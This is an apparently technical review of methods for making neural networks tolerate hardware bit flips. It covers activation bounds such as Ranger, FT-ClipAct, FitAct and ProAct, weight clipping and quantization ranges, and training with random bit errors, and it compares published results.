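Geissler and colleagues treat an infinity or NaN as an error that the system has detected but cannot correct. They assume that the system then reruns the inference, switches to another classifier, or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. With ten weight flips, range restriction cut the share of runs that produced an infinity or NaN from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50, but left it at 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet. Rerunning the inference clears an activation fault, but after a weight fault it will probably fail in the same way unless the system reloads the weights first.

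A check on the largest value also misses problems that shift many activations slightly. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that covers both cases. It sums each feature map, takes the smallest sum in the layer, the largest and nine levels in between, and compares them with the ranges seen on clean inputs. A memory fault typically shifts the top levels a lot, while noise, blur or poor contrast in the image shifts many levels slightly. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that an engineer can read, then predicts whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong and why.

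Across five network types, including three that locate objects in a scene, the full version reached at least 96% precision and 98% recall. It worked almost as well when it monitored only two or three layers. About two-thirds of the test data was faulty, so precision would be lower in real use, where faults are rarer. Unlike a plain range check, its alarm helps identify the right remedy by distinguishing corrupted weights, which can be reloaded, from input problems such as a dirty lens.

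*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) combines the results of successive inferences to distinguish persistent problems, such as a corrupted weight, from those that affect a single inference. At each inference, its hardware monitor compares eight numbers, including the largest activation in one of the later layers, with their normal ranges. In tests on CIFAR-10, after a few inferences the monitor reliably detected weight faults that lowered accuracy. It raised alarms hardly more often for harmless weight faults than for a network without faults.

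Waiting for several alarms in a row helps distinguish a corrupted weight from a false alarm, because false alarms rarely repeat by chance. If 1% of clean inferences trigger an alarm and the alarms are independent, three in a row happen about once in a million times. If a corrupted weight triggers the alarm on 90% of inputs, three in a row happen 73% of the time. But successive camera frames are not independent. One unusual scene can push activations past a bound in frame after frame, so a real system would need a longer run of alarms or alarms from varied scenes.

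Even a long run of alarms can come from a failing sensor rather than a corrupt weight. Reloading the weights from a clean copy is an easy way to check. If the alarms stop, a flipped weight was probably the cause. If they continue, the fault may be in the sensor, the clean copy or the chip itself.

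## Choosing activation thresholds

A threshold that is too high lets faulty values through to the next layer. One that is too low changes healthy values, so the network makes mistakes even without hardware faults. Suppose a layer's healthy activations run from 0 to 45. A threshold of 400 would let a faulty 350 through, while a threshold of 20 would alter every healthy value above 20.

Zeroing healthy values that exceed the threshold does more harm than saturating them, so a designer who chooses zeroing has to set the threshold more carefully.

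There are four main ways to choose activation thresholds. In order of increasing effort, a designer can use the largest activation observed on clean inputs, use a percentile of those activations, search for a good value while injecting faults, or train the thresholds as if they were weights.

### The largest observed value

Chen and colleagues used about 20% of the training data to find each layer's maximum activation for Ranger. For VGG16, this meant processing 186,056 ImageNet images, which took about an hour and has to be done only once. As they added images, each layer's maximum quickly approached its final value.

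A designer can use basic probability to estimate how much profiling data is enough. Suppose the designer profiles a network on n images and later inputs come from the same source. For any one layer, a new image is as likely as each of the profiled images to produce the largest activation, so it exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). Chen and colleagues profiled 13 activation layers in VGG16 on 186,056 images. The chance that a new image exceeds at least one maximum is then at most 13/186,057, or about 3.5 images in 50,000. They counted 5, which is close to the estimate.

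By the same formula, a designer with 13 thresholds needs a sample of about 130,000 images to keep crossings below one image in 10,000. With only 3,000 images, up to one image in 230 could cross a threshold.

Crossings at that rate need not reduce accuracy much if the network uses saturation. *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani, 2025) reports tests of Ranger on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with maxima taken from only 3,000 training images. Using one maximum per layer reduced fault-free accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

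The formula fails when the inputs change. If a designer profiles a driving network in daylight and the car then drives at night, threshold crossings may be far more common than in the profiling sample. The profiling set should therefore include the unusual conditions the network will be used in, even if they are rare in the training data.

### A percentile of the observed values

If the threshold is the largest sampled activation, a single outlier can put it far above nearly everything the layer produces. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which 99.9% of the sampled activations don't exceed, is unaffected by how large the remaining values are.

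Chen and colleagues tried this on the version of the Dave steering network that they had retrained to output degrees. These are its errors without any bit flips:

| Bound | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.651° | 6.069° |
| Observed maximum | 2.651° | 6.069° |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.883° | 8.572° |
| 99th percentile | 4.077° | 12.370° |
| 98th percentile | 4.884° | 13.940° |

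Lowering the activation bound from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile reduced the share of bit flips that changed the angle by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Across all four error limits, the average SDC rate was 2.9% with the lower bound, compared with 22.54% without protection. Judging by the average error, the accuracy loss was marginal, as Chen and colleagues say.

But the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by 41%, compared with 9% for the average error. This suggests that a few frames got much worse while most hardly changed. To estimate roughly how bad those frames might be, suppose the new bound adds an error of d degrees to a fraction p of the frames and leaves the rest unchanged. The average error rose by 0.232 degrees, so p × d ≈ 0.232. The mean squared error rose by about 36.6, so p × d² ≈ 36.6. Dividing the second by the first gives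 d ≈ 158 degrees, so p is about 0.15%, or about one frame in 700.

These frames may well be sharp turns, where the network probably needs its largest activations. If the estimate is right, the tighter bound does more harm than good. It prevents an error of more than 120 degrees in about 2% of the inferences that suffer a bit flip, but causes errors of that size in 0.15% of all inferences. Bit flips would have to strike about one inference in 13 for the bound to prevent as many of these errors as it causes.

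Two averages aren't enough to prove that the errors follow this pattern. A designer can easily check by looking at the worst frames, since the average alone would not show the problem.

Percentile bounds also make a range check useless for detecting faults. The percentile is computed over individual activations rather than whole images, so in a layer with 50,000 activations, an average of 50 per image will exceed the 99.9th percentile even without a fault.

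### Searching with injected faults

Choosing the maximum or a percentile as the threshold doesn't account for how faults affect the network. Hoang and colleagues address this in FT-ClipAct, which starts from each layer's observed maximum and searches for a threshold that keeps accuracy high under faults. FT-ClipAct sets out-of-range activations to zero.

One way to score a threshold is to flip random weight bits at a series of fault rates, plot the network's accuracy against the fault rate, and measure the area under the curve. If the threshold is too high, accuracy starts high but soon falls as the fault rate rises, and if it is too low, accuracy is low from the start. A threshold between the two usually gives the largest area.

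Scoring every possible threshold would take too long, so the search tests a few evenly spaced values and then narrows the range. The example below uses invented scores for a layer whose largest observed activation is 12. A score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every fault rate.

| Round | Range | Scores at the tested thresholds | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 12 | 0: 0.10; 4: 0.71; 8: 0.64; 12: 0.52 | 4 |
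| 2 | 0 to 8 | 0: 0.10; 2.7: 0.58; 5.3: 0.75; 8: 0.64 | 5.3 |

A threshold of 0 makes the whole layer output zeros, so the network scores 0.10, which is chance level for ten classes. The best score in the first round is at 4. If the scores have a single peak, it must lie between the neighboring test points, 0 and 8, so the second round covers that range. The best score in the second round is at 5.3, so a third round would search between 2.7 and 8. The designer stops when the range is narrow enough or the score no longer improves.

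Random faults make the scores noisy, which can lead the search to the wrong interval. Using the same set of bit flips for every threshold removes much of this noise. The search is also slow. If each score requires 50 runs at each of six fault rates, testing one threshold in one layer takes 300 evaluations of the network.

The thresholds from this search raised AlexNet's average accuracy by about 18 percentage points at a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Hoang and colleagues report an average improvement of 68.92% for VGG-16 at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵. This figure is presumably in percentage points, since an unprotected network probably performs close to chance at that rate.

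If a designer plots average accuracy against fault rate, a threshold that occasionally fails badly can score higher than one that is slightly worse on average but never fails. For a safety-critical system, it makes more sense to plot the lowest accuracy of any run at each fault rate, or the accuracy that 95% of runs exceed.

The search can also reduce fault-free accuracy. In Ahmadilivani's comparison, FT-ClipAct lowered it by 0.90 to 4.69 percentage points, more than any other method in all six combinations of network and dataset. Ahmadilivani attributes this to the search being so slow that the testers could use only 1,000 training images.

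The score may also be partly responsible. Fault-free accuracy is the starting point of the curve and adds almost nothing to the area beneath it. A threshold that loses four points without faults can therefore still get the best score if it gains enough at high fault rates. A designer can prevent this by rejecting any threshold that lowers fault-free accuracy by more than a set amount.

### One learned threshold per neuron

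Even the best threshold for a layer is a compromise between its neurons. Ghavami and colleagues varied the threshold in the second layer of VGG16 at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵. Lowering it raised accuracy under faults until fault-free accuracy began to drop sharply, and at that point accuracy under faults was still well below the fault-free level. They found that the largest normal output differed widely from neuron to neuron, so any single threshold was too loose for some neurons and too tight for others.

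In language models, some channels (positions in the list of activations) can have far larger values than others in the same layer. *Rotated Robustness* shows a channel in one layer of OPT-125M that reaches a magnitude of about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay within ±0.2. A single bound for the layer must be at least 6 to avoid clipping the large channel, so a fault could raise a neighboring channel to about 30 times its usual limit without exceeding the bound.

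FitAct, a method by Ghavami and colleagues, gives every neuron its own threshold. VGG16 on CIFAR-10 has about 276,000 neurons, far too many to search for their thresholds one by one. Gradient descent, which also trains a network's weights, can adjust all the thresholds at once. It calculates how a small change in each threshold would affect the error, then moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

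Gradient descent can't work with an abrupt cutoff. If a neuron's value is 7 and its threshold is 10, moving the threshold to 9.9 changes nothing, so there is no slope to follow. FitAct replaces the cutoff with a smooth curve, where λ is the neuron's threshold and k sets the steepness:

f(x) = max(0, x − x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ))))

Ghavami and colleagues do not give the sign of k, but it has to be negative. With a positive k, the function suppresses small values and passes large ones, the opposite of what it should do. Here are the results for a threshold of 10:

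| Input x | Output with k = −2 | Output with k = +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.0002 |
| 9 | 7.93 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 11 | 1.31 | 9.69 |
| 15 | 0.0007 | 15.00 |

With k = −2, the function works almost like zeroing, except near the threshold, where it also shrinks healthy values. For example, it reduces a 9 to 7.93 even though 9 is below the threshold. A steeper curve would distort fewer healthy values, but its slope would be useful for gradient descent over a narrower range.

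Training starts with each threshold at the neuron's largest output on the training data. The weights stay fixed, and only the thresholds change, to minimize this loss:

loss = classification loss + (ζ/N) × (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

N is the number of neurons, and ζ scales the second term. That term pushes every threshold down, the largest most strongly. The classification loss opposes this wherever a lower threshold would cause mistakes. A neuron whose high outputs matter can therefore keep a high threshold, while the thresholds of less important neurons fall.

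Ghavami and colleagues also require fault-free accuracy to fall by less than a chosen amount, δ. The loss formula doesn't contain δ, so a designer has to measure accuracy separately and reduce ζ if it falls by δ or more.

This training uses no injected faults. It relies on the assumption that lower thresholds give better protection, which is reasonable for zeroing but does not identify the most exposed neurons. Its benefit is speed, since training the thresholds took about 21 minutes for ResNet50, 4 for VGG16 and 1 for AlexNet, compared with 340, 60 and 17 minutes for training the networks.

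At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, VGG16 kept 90.28% accuracy with FitAct and 61.63% with FT-ClipAct. ResNet50 kept 84.81% with FitAct and 52.47% with FT-ClipAct. FitAct's extra thresholds take up memory and slow the network down somewhat.

### ProAct: separate thresholds only where they matter most

Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and other colleagues developed ProAct in 2024, after finding that faults distorted activations most in the last layer before the output. ProAct gives each neuron in that layer its own threshold and uses one threshold for each of the other layers. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this reduces the number of thresholds from about 276,000 to about 2,000.

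ProAct trains the thresholds one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. The loss has three parts: the difference between the network's outputs and those of the original network without thresholds, the usual classification loss, and a penalty on large thresholds, as in FitAct. Comparing outputs gives more information than checking the label alone, because a threshold can change the scores without changing the predicted class.

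Ahmadilivani's thesis compares all three methods under random bit flips in both the weights and the thresholds. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost on CIFAR-10, with the part of the loss that occurs even without faults in brackets.

| Network and fault rate | FT-ClipAct | FitAct | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 10⁻⁶ | 7.67 (0.90) | 4.34 (0.78) | 2.52 (0.29) |
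| VGG-16, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.19 (1.15) | 2.61 (1.14) | 1.88 (1.00) |
| ResNet-50, 10⁻⁶ | 9.09 (4.69) | 1.53 (0.30) | 1.42 (0.22) |

ProAct lost the least accuracy in every row, but its lead over FitAct in ResNet-50 is only 0.11 points. The choice of fault rates may favor ProAct slightly, because the testers picked rates at which its own loss was below 5%. More than half of ProAct's loss in VGG-16 and more than half of FT-ClipAct's loss in ResNet-50 occur even without faults.

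Networks were much harder to protect on CIFAR-100. At a fault rate of only 10⁻⁷, VGG-16 lost 4.40 points of accuracy with ProAct, 6.34 with FitAct and 6.74 with FT-ClipAct. Without faults, ProAct lowered accuracy on this dataset by 0.10 to 0.51 points and FitAct by 0.03 to 0.83, though FitAct's loss was smaller than ProAct's in ResNet-50.

A bit flip can also corrupt any stored threshold. If one neuron's threshold drops to nearly zero, the network loses that neuron. The same error in a layer's threshold wipes out the whole layer when activations above the threshold are set to zero. There are so few layer thresholds that a designer can store three copies of each and use the value that at least two of them share.

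Engineers can compare the methods on their own network with the *Reliable ReLU Toolbox (RReLU) To Enhance Resilience of DNNs*, the code that accompanies ProAct, which is available on PyPI. The toolbox replaces the network's ReLU functions with bounded versions, finds the thresholds using one of several methods, and measures accuracy at chosen fault rates.

### Why the same method gets such different results

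Ranger removed almost all wrong answers from image classifiers in Chen and colleagues' tests but gave little protection in Ghavami and colleagues' tests. Both results are believable because the two groups tested very different faults.

Chen and colleagues mainly tested Ranger against a single wrong intermediate result that lasted for one inference. Ghavami and colleagues flipped bits in the stored weights. At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a VGG16 with 14.7 million 32-bit weights receives about 1,400 flips, which affect every image.

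The fixed-point number format, with one sign bit, 15 integer bits and 16 fraction bits, made the flips more harmful. A flip in the sign bit or any integer bit changes a weight by at least 1, which is at least 20 times a typical weight of around 0.05. Half of all flips do this, whereas in 32-bit floating point usually only one of the 32 bits, the top exponent bit, is dangerous. At a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 15% of the filters in VGG16 would contain at least one weight changed this much. Saturation then holds many feature maps at their maximum, and the errors add up in the next layer.

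The results for FT-ClipAct are harder to reconcile. Ghavami and colleagues found that FitAct outperformed it by almost 29 percentage points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In Ahmadilivani's comparison, which used the same dataset, fault rate and number format, the gap was 0.58 points. FitAct did about equally well in both studies, so the discrepancy between them comes almost entirely from FT-ClipAct's results.

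This may be because the groups set FT-ClipAct's thresholds differently. Ghavami and colleagues describe all the earlier methods, including FT-ClipAct, as setting the threshold to the largest activation observed in each layer. If they tested FT-ClipAct that way, they left out its main step, the search that lowers the threshold. Ahmadilivani's comparison included the search. FitAct's advantage over a properly tuned layer threshold is therefore probably much smaller than its paper suggests.

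Independent tests also show that the ranking of protection methods depends on the type of fault. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods on five small networks, under single bit flips in weights and, separately, under errors in neuron outputs that imitate faulty arithmetic units in a graphics processor. Methods that fit activation bounds to the network generally did better than the alternatives, which included a median filter and triplicated computation.

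One of the five methods replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which has a fixed ceiling of 6. In ResNet18, this version lost at most 13% accuracy from single weight flips but more than 35% from the simulated arithmetic faults. A threshold that protects against one type of fault may not protect against another, so a designer should test it on the faults that the hardware is likely to produce.

Some activation functions have a built-in upper limit, which suits the network because it is trained with that limit from the start. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares ReLU with the sigmoid (a smooth curve between 0 and 1) and the hard sigmoid (a version made of straight lines). The average error rate after bit flips was 4.21% with ReLU, 2.55% with the sigmoid and 2.30% with the hard sigmoid.

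The improvement is modest, partly because a ceiling can't stop NaN. A weight between 1 and 2 has an exponent field of 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111111, which floating-point formats reserve for infinity and NaN. In the two sigmoid networks, almost all the errors from flips in the top exponent bit came from weights in this range.

### Spotting a bad threshold and choosing a method

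The clearest sign that a threshold is too low is a loss of accuracy on clean inputs not used for profiling. An average may hide the damage, as the steering network shows, so the designer should also check the accuracy of each class and the largest individual errors. Another warning sign is that activations often cross the threshold on clean inputs, especially if out-of-range values are set to zero.

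A threshold that is too high causes no trouble until a fault occurs, so a designer has to test for it. One test is to lower the threshold by a tenth and repeat the fault injection. If accuracy under faults improves and clean accuracy stays the same, the threshold was too high. Another test is to compare the layer's maximum with the maxima of its individual neurons. If a few neurons reach 6 and most never exceed 0.2, a single threshold will protect most of the layer poorly. If the maximum keeps rising as the designer profiles more data, that suggests outliers or too small a sample.

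The choice of method depends mainly on how often the network is faulty. A tight threshold lowers accuracy all the time but helps only during a fault. If it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by c percentage points and recovers g points when the network is faulty, it is worthwhile only if the network is faulty more than c/g of the time.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, FitAct lowered accuracy by 1.14 points in Ahmadilivani's comparison. In Ghavami and colleagues' tests at a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, it kept accuracy around 80 points above the unprotected network's roughly 10%, while Ranger gave almost no protection. Dividing 1.14 by 80 gives about 1.4%, so FitAct would have higher average accuracy than Ranger only if the weights were that corrupted for more than about 20 minutes a day. That rate corresponds to about 1,400 flipped weight bits, and a computer with working error correction should never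 come close to that much damage.

When memory is protected and faults are rare, the best choice is to set the threshold at the observed maximum and saturate larger values to it. This takes about an hour, barely reduces accuracy, and handles single errors in the arithmetic circuits well. A percentile is worth trying only if the maximum clearly comes from a few outliers, and only if the worst errors on clean inputs are checked.

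Setting activations above a tuned threshold to zero is worthwhile if the memory has no error correction and flipped weights can stay in place for a long time. Searching for one threshold per layer is enough when the neurons in each layer have similar maximum activations and the designer can do thousands of test runs. Learned thresholds are better when the maximums differ widely. ProAct is the natural first choice because it did at least as well as FitAct under faults and used less than a hundredth as many thresholds in VGG-16.

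## Bounding the weights during training and in storage

Bounding the weights limits the error at its source, whereas an activation bound acts only after a faulty weight has multiplied its inputs. This matters most in 8-bit networks, where a flipped weight stays within its layer's range and seldom pushes an activation past a bound. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, tested six small INT8 regression networks. Over a wide range of fault rates, Ranger and a second form of activation clipping removed only 1% to 2% of the extra error that bit flips caused.

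### Why the stored range sets the size of the error

In a quantized network, the scale factor, or step size, Δ, is the gap between neighboring values that a weight can take. For weights between −q_max and q_max, stored in m bits each, the common formula is:

Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1)

The stored integer is w/Δ with the fractional part dropped. A flip in the lowest bit changes the weight by Δ, and the change doubles with each higher bit. A flip in the top bit changes the weight by slightly more than q_max, which is half the range.

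Suppose every weight in an 8-bit layer lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A top-bit flip then changes a weight by about 0.1. If the layer also contains one outlier weight of 1.0, q_max rises to 1.0, and the same flip changes any weight in the layer by about 1.0, even if the outlier itself has no fault.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the average damage when every bit flips independently with probability p. For quantized weights, the expected squared error grows with the square of the step size. Each bit contributes p times the square of the change it causes. Adding up the bits and inserting the formula for Δ gives, for small p:

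expected squared error per weight ≈ (4/3) × p × q_max²

The number of bits cancels out, so storing weights in four bits instead of eight does not reduce this error unless the range shrinks too. Halving the range cuts the error to a quarter. The top bit accounts for three quarters of the total. In Ma and Bloom's measurements on whole networks, the damage was less concentrated in the top bit but followed the same order. The top bit caused 55.5% of the damage, the next bit 31.6%, and the other six bits together 12.8%.

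A designer can limit how many weights an outlier affects by giving each layer its own range. The protection method *SANAI* (2026) goes further, with a separate range for each output channel (the weights that feed one output of a layer). But each range adds a scale factor that a flip can corrupt. Many formats also store a zero-point for each range (an integer that marks where zero lies), and a flip in the zero-point shifts all the weights in that range together.

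Bacellar and colleagues calculate how likely a random bit flip is to hit these shared numbers. In a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, one 32-bit scale factor and one 8-bit zero-point, the shared numbers take up 40 of 800,040 bits, or about one in 20,000. If each of 100 channels has its own scale factor and zero-point, the share rises to about one in 200, which is still few enough bits to store in three copies.

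### Range, rounding and unsigned integers

The most detailed tests of weight ranges come from research on saving energy. A chip uses less power if its memory runs below the rated voltage, but more memory cells fail as the voltage drops. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, wanted networks that could tolerate these failures. Tolerating a fault rate of 1% would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy.

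These rates are far higher than those in the earlier tests of activation bounds. The main network tested, an image classifier called SimpleNet with 5.5 million weights, receives about 440,000 bit flips at a rate of 1%. Ordinary error correction fails at this rate because 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors.

Stutz and colleagues first changed only the way the network stores its 8-bit weights. They measured the share of wrong answers on CIFAR-10, averaged over 50 random fault patterns. In this table, each row adds one change to the row above:

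| Storage | Error without faults | Error at 0.05% | Error at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetric range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| One symmetric range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range from smallest to largest weight | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

Moving from one range per network to one per layer makes by far the largest difference at the lower rate. All five networks have nearly the same accuracy without faults, so a designer who checks only this accuracy would not notice the problem.

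Rounding means storing w/Δ as the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction, so 12.7 becomes 13 rather than 12. With eight bits, rounding reduced the average error in the weights by only 2%, yet the network's error rate at a fault rate of 0.5% fell from 17.00% to 11.28%. Rounding mattered much more with four bits, where each step is far larger. Without rounding, a 4-bit network had an error rate of 5.81% when fault-free but fell to chance level at a fault rate of 0.01%. With rounding, its error rate at that fault rate was 5.49%.

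The benefit of unsigned integers is less certain. Stutz and colleagues attribute it to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight once the range is off-center. But a flip in any given bit changes the weight by the same number of steps in both encodings. In an 8-bit weight, for example, a flip in the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, into the other half of the range. At the lower fault rate, unsigned integers did slightly worse. Each row comes from a separately trained network, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

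The evidence for the full package is stronger. Stutz and colleagues also trained networks without quantization and converted them to eight bits afterward. At a fault rate of 1%, these networks had an error of 51.83% with the standard format and 30.58% with the full package.

### Clipping the weights at every training step

Weight clipping prevents outliers from forming in the first place. The designer picks a limit, w_max, and each training step then does the following:

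1. It sets every weight above w_max to w_max and every weight below −w_max to −w_max.
2. It quantizes the clipped weights and runs a batch of training images through the network.
3. It calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error.
4. It applies those changes to the unquantized weights, which the next step clips again.

The quantization range adapts to the weights, so q_max cannot exceed w_max. Normalization layers multiply their inputs by a stored number that is normally close to 1. Clipping that number to 0.1 would shrink every activation, so Stutz and colleagues store and clip its difference from 1 instead.

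Smaller weights do not by themselves make a network more robust. If every weight shrinks to a tenth of its size, the error from a top-bit flip also shrinks to a tenth, so it stays the same size relative to the weights. ReLU networks usually give the same answer when all their weights shrink together, so the smaller weights add no protection.

Stutz and colleagues confirmed this with networks whose predictions do not depend on the overall scale of the weights. At a fault rate of 1%, an unclipped network had an error of 35.25%. After they shrank its weights to the range of a network trained with clipping at 0.25, its error was 35.28%. The clipped network's error was 16.09%.

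The gain comes from how clipping interacts with the training loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right label. High confidence requires a large gap between that label's score and the others. A network can easily produce this gap with a few large weights, but when weights are clipped to a low limit, it must combine many small ones.

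Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and must output 1. It could use one weight of 1.0 and nine weights of 0. The layer's q_max is then at least 1.0, so a top-bit flip in any of the ten weights changes the output by about 1. If weights are limited to 0.1, all ten must be 0.1. The same number of bits are exposed to faults, but a top-bit flip now changes the output by only about 0.1.

In networks trained with w_max at 0.1, the weights in some layers were up to five times smaller than without clipping, but fewer were zero and more lay close to the layer's maximum. Average confidence on clean inputs hardly changed, at 96.66% with clipping and 97.42% without.

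Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network toward 90% confidence in the right label instead of 100%. If the pressure for high confidence spreads the decision over many weights, relaxing it should undo some of the benefit. At a fault rate of 1%, smoothing raised the error from 13.08% to 29.40% with w_max at 0.15, but only from 7.18% to 7.30% with w_max at 0.05, perhaps because the tighter limit means that even 90% confidence requires most of the weights.

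Smoothing also directly narrows the gap between the scores, and a narrower gap is easier for any fault to close. The test result is therefore consistent with the explanation but cannot prove it alone. Combined with the shrinking test and the change in the weights, it is good evidence for the explanation.

### Choosing the limit

These are Stutz and colleagues' results for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10, including a lower fault rate:

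| w_max | Error without faults | Error at 0.1% | Error at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32% | 5.54% | 32.05% |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 5.31% | 13.08% |
| 0.1 | 4.82% | 5.58% | 8.93% |
| 0.05 | 5.44% | 5.90% | 7.18% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 7.40% | 8.18% |

A designer can rule out 0.025 because 0.05 is better in every column. Average confidence on clean inputs also drops from 95.90% at 0.05 to 84.69% at 0.025, a sign that the network can no longer produce a large gap between the scores.

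The best choice among the remaining limits depends on the fault rate. If the memory always runs at a fault rate of 1%, a limit of 0.05 gives the lowest error. At 0.1%, the best limit is 0.15, and tighter limits add more error than they prevent.

If a network is only sometimes faulty, the limit that minimizes its average error depends on how much of the time it is faulty. Going from no limit to 0.15 adds 0.10 points of error without faults but removes 18.97 points at a fault rate of 1%, so it lowers the average error if the network spends more than about 0.5% of its time at that rate. Tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.1 lowers the average only if that share is above about 9%, and tightening it further to 0.05 only if it is above about 26%.

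These values of w_max can't be copied to another network. The practical way to choose a limit is to train without one, note the largest weights, and then lower the limit until accuracy or confidence on clean inputs starts to fall.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) found in a follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, that the first and last layers usually have much larger weights than the others, so a single limit may constrain only those layers. They gave each layer a limit in proportion to its largest weight in an unclipped network, but never less than a fifth of w_max. If w_max is 0.2, the layer with the largest weight gets a limit of 0.2. A layer whose largest weight is 30% as large gets 0.06, and one at 10% gets the minimum of 0.04.

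Per-layer limits with w_max at 0.2 gave an error of 4.71% without faults and 6.53% at a fault rate of 1%, compared with 5.44% and 7.18% for the shared limit of 0.05.

The type of normalization can matter as much as the clipping limit. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization, which calculates its averages separately for each input. When they switched to batch normalization, which uses averages stored during training, the unclipped network's error at a fault rate of 0.5% rose from 11.28% to 52.52%. Clipping at 0.1 reduced this to 8.25%. They suspect that the stored averages no longer match the activations once bit flips have changed them. Calculating the averages from the current batch of test images instead lowered the unclipped network's error to 9.63%, which supports this explanation.

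### Training with random bit flips

Random bit error training exposes the network to bit flips as it learns. Each training step runs the same images through the network twice, once with the correct quantized weights and once with a new random set of bits flipped. It then adds the gradients from both passes and uses the sum to update the correct weights. Stutz and colleagues introduce the flips only after the network has learned the basics, because flips from the beginning can prevent it from learning at all.

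The results for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10 show what the flips add to clipping:

| Training | Error without faults | Error at 1% | Error at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Common limit of 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Common limit of 0.1 and random flips | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| Per-layer limits, w_max 0.25 | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Per-layer limits, w_max 0.25, and random flips | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

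Clipping brings most of the improvement, and the random flips help more as the fault rate rises. The second pass roughly doubles the computation for training but adds none at inference. Training with random flips but without clipping works less well, because the network then develops more large weights.

The flips used in training have to be random. Other researchers had measured which cells fail in a particular chip and trained the network on that fixed pattern. When Stutz and colleagues trained on a fixed pattern at a fault rate of 2.5%, the error was 7.41% on that pattern but 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate. Without clipping, even removing some of the flips raised the error of a network trained this way, from 7.87% on the full pattern to 14.14% on a subset of it at a rate of 1%.

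Networks trained on random flips also worked with fault patterns measured on real chips. The error was 7.58% on one chip at a fault rate of about 2.75%. On a second chip, whose faults clustered along memory columns, the error was 7.34% at a fault rate of about 1.08%. Stutz and colleagues estimate that 8-bit networks could save about 20% of the energy on CIFAR-10 while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

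Networks tolerate fewer faults on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a fault rate of only 0.001% raised the error of a normally trained ResNet-18 by more than 7 percentage points. Training with random bit flips also gave a smaller improvement over clipping on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Weight limits cannot replace protection for the activations, and tight limits can increase the error that activation faults cause. With per-layer limits and a fault rate of 0.5% in the activations, lowering w_max from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the error from 21.58% to 27.36%. Training with activation flips at that rate reduced the error to 10.16% but lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point.

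### Bounding weights without full retraining

Even if training clips a floating-point weight, a later flip in its top exponent bit can still make it enormous, so floating-point networks need a bound that acts when the processor reads the weight.

The simplest way to bound stored weights is a clamp, which sets any weight outside the layer's range to the nearest limit as it loads. If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the clamp turns a corrupted value of 3.4 × 10³⁷ into 0.5. It never changes an uncorrupted weight, because the designer knows every weight in advance. A bound on activations can change a correct value, since a new input can always produce a new maximum. Clipping weights during training also works well with a clamp, because it narrows the range that the clamp enforces.

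If all weights are smaller than 2, software can make a more exact repair by resetting the top exponent bit to 0 on every read, which recovers the original weight. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) checked four standard ImageNet classifiers and found only two weights outside this range. A designer can clamp such weights before storage or keep them in a separate list.

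They report that clamping AlexNet's weights to this range lowered its accuracy from 57.55% to 56.50%. The first figure may be a misprint, since they give AlexNet's normal accuracy as 56.55% elsewhere. The loss would then be only 0.05 percentage points, which is more plausible when at most two weights change.

Another option is to pass each stored weight through a function with a limited output. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, tested Tanh, arctangent and softsign, which is x/(1 + |x|). The network trains with the function applied, so it learns stored values that give useful weights once transformed. With Tanh, no finite stored value can produce a weight larger than 1.

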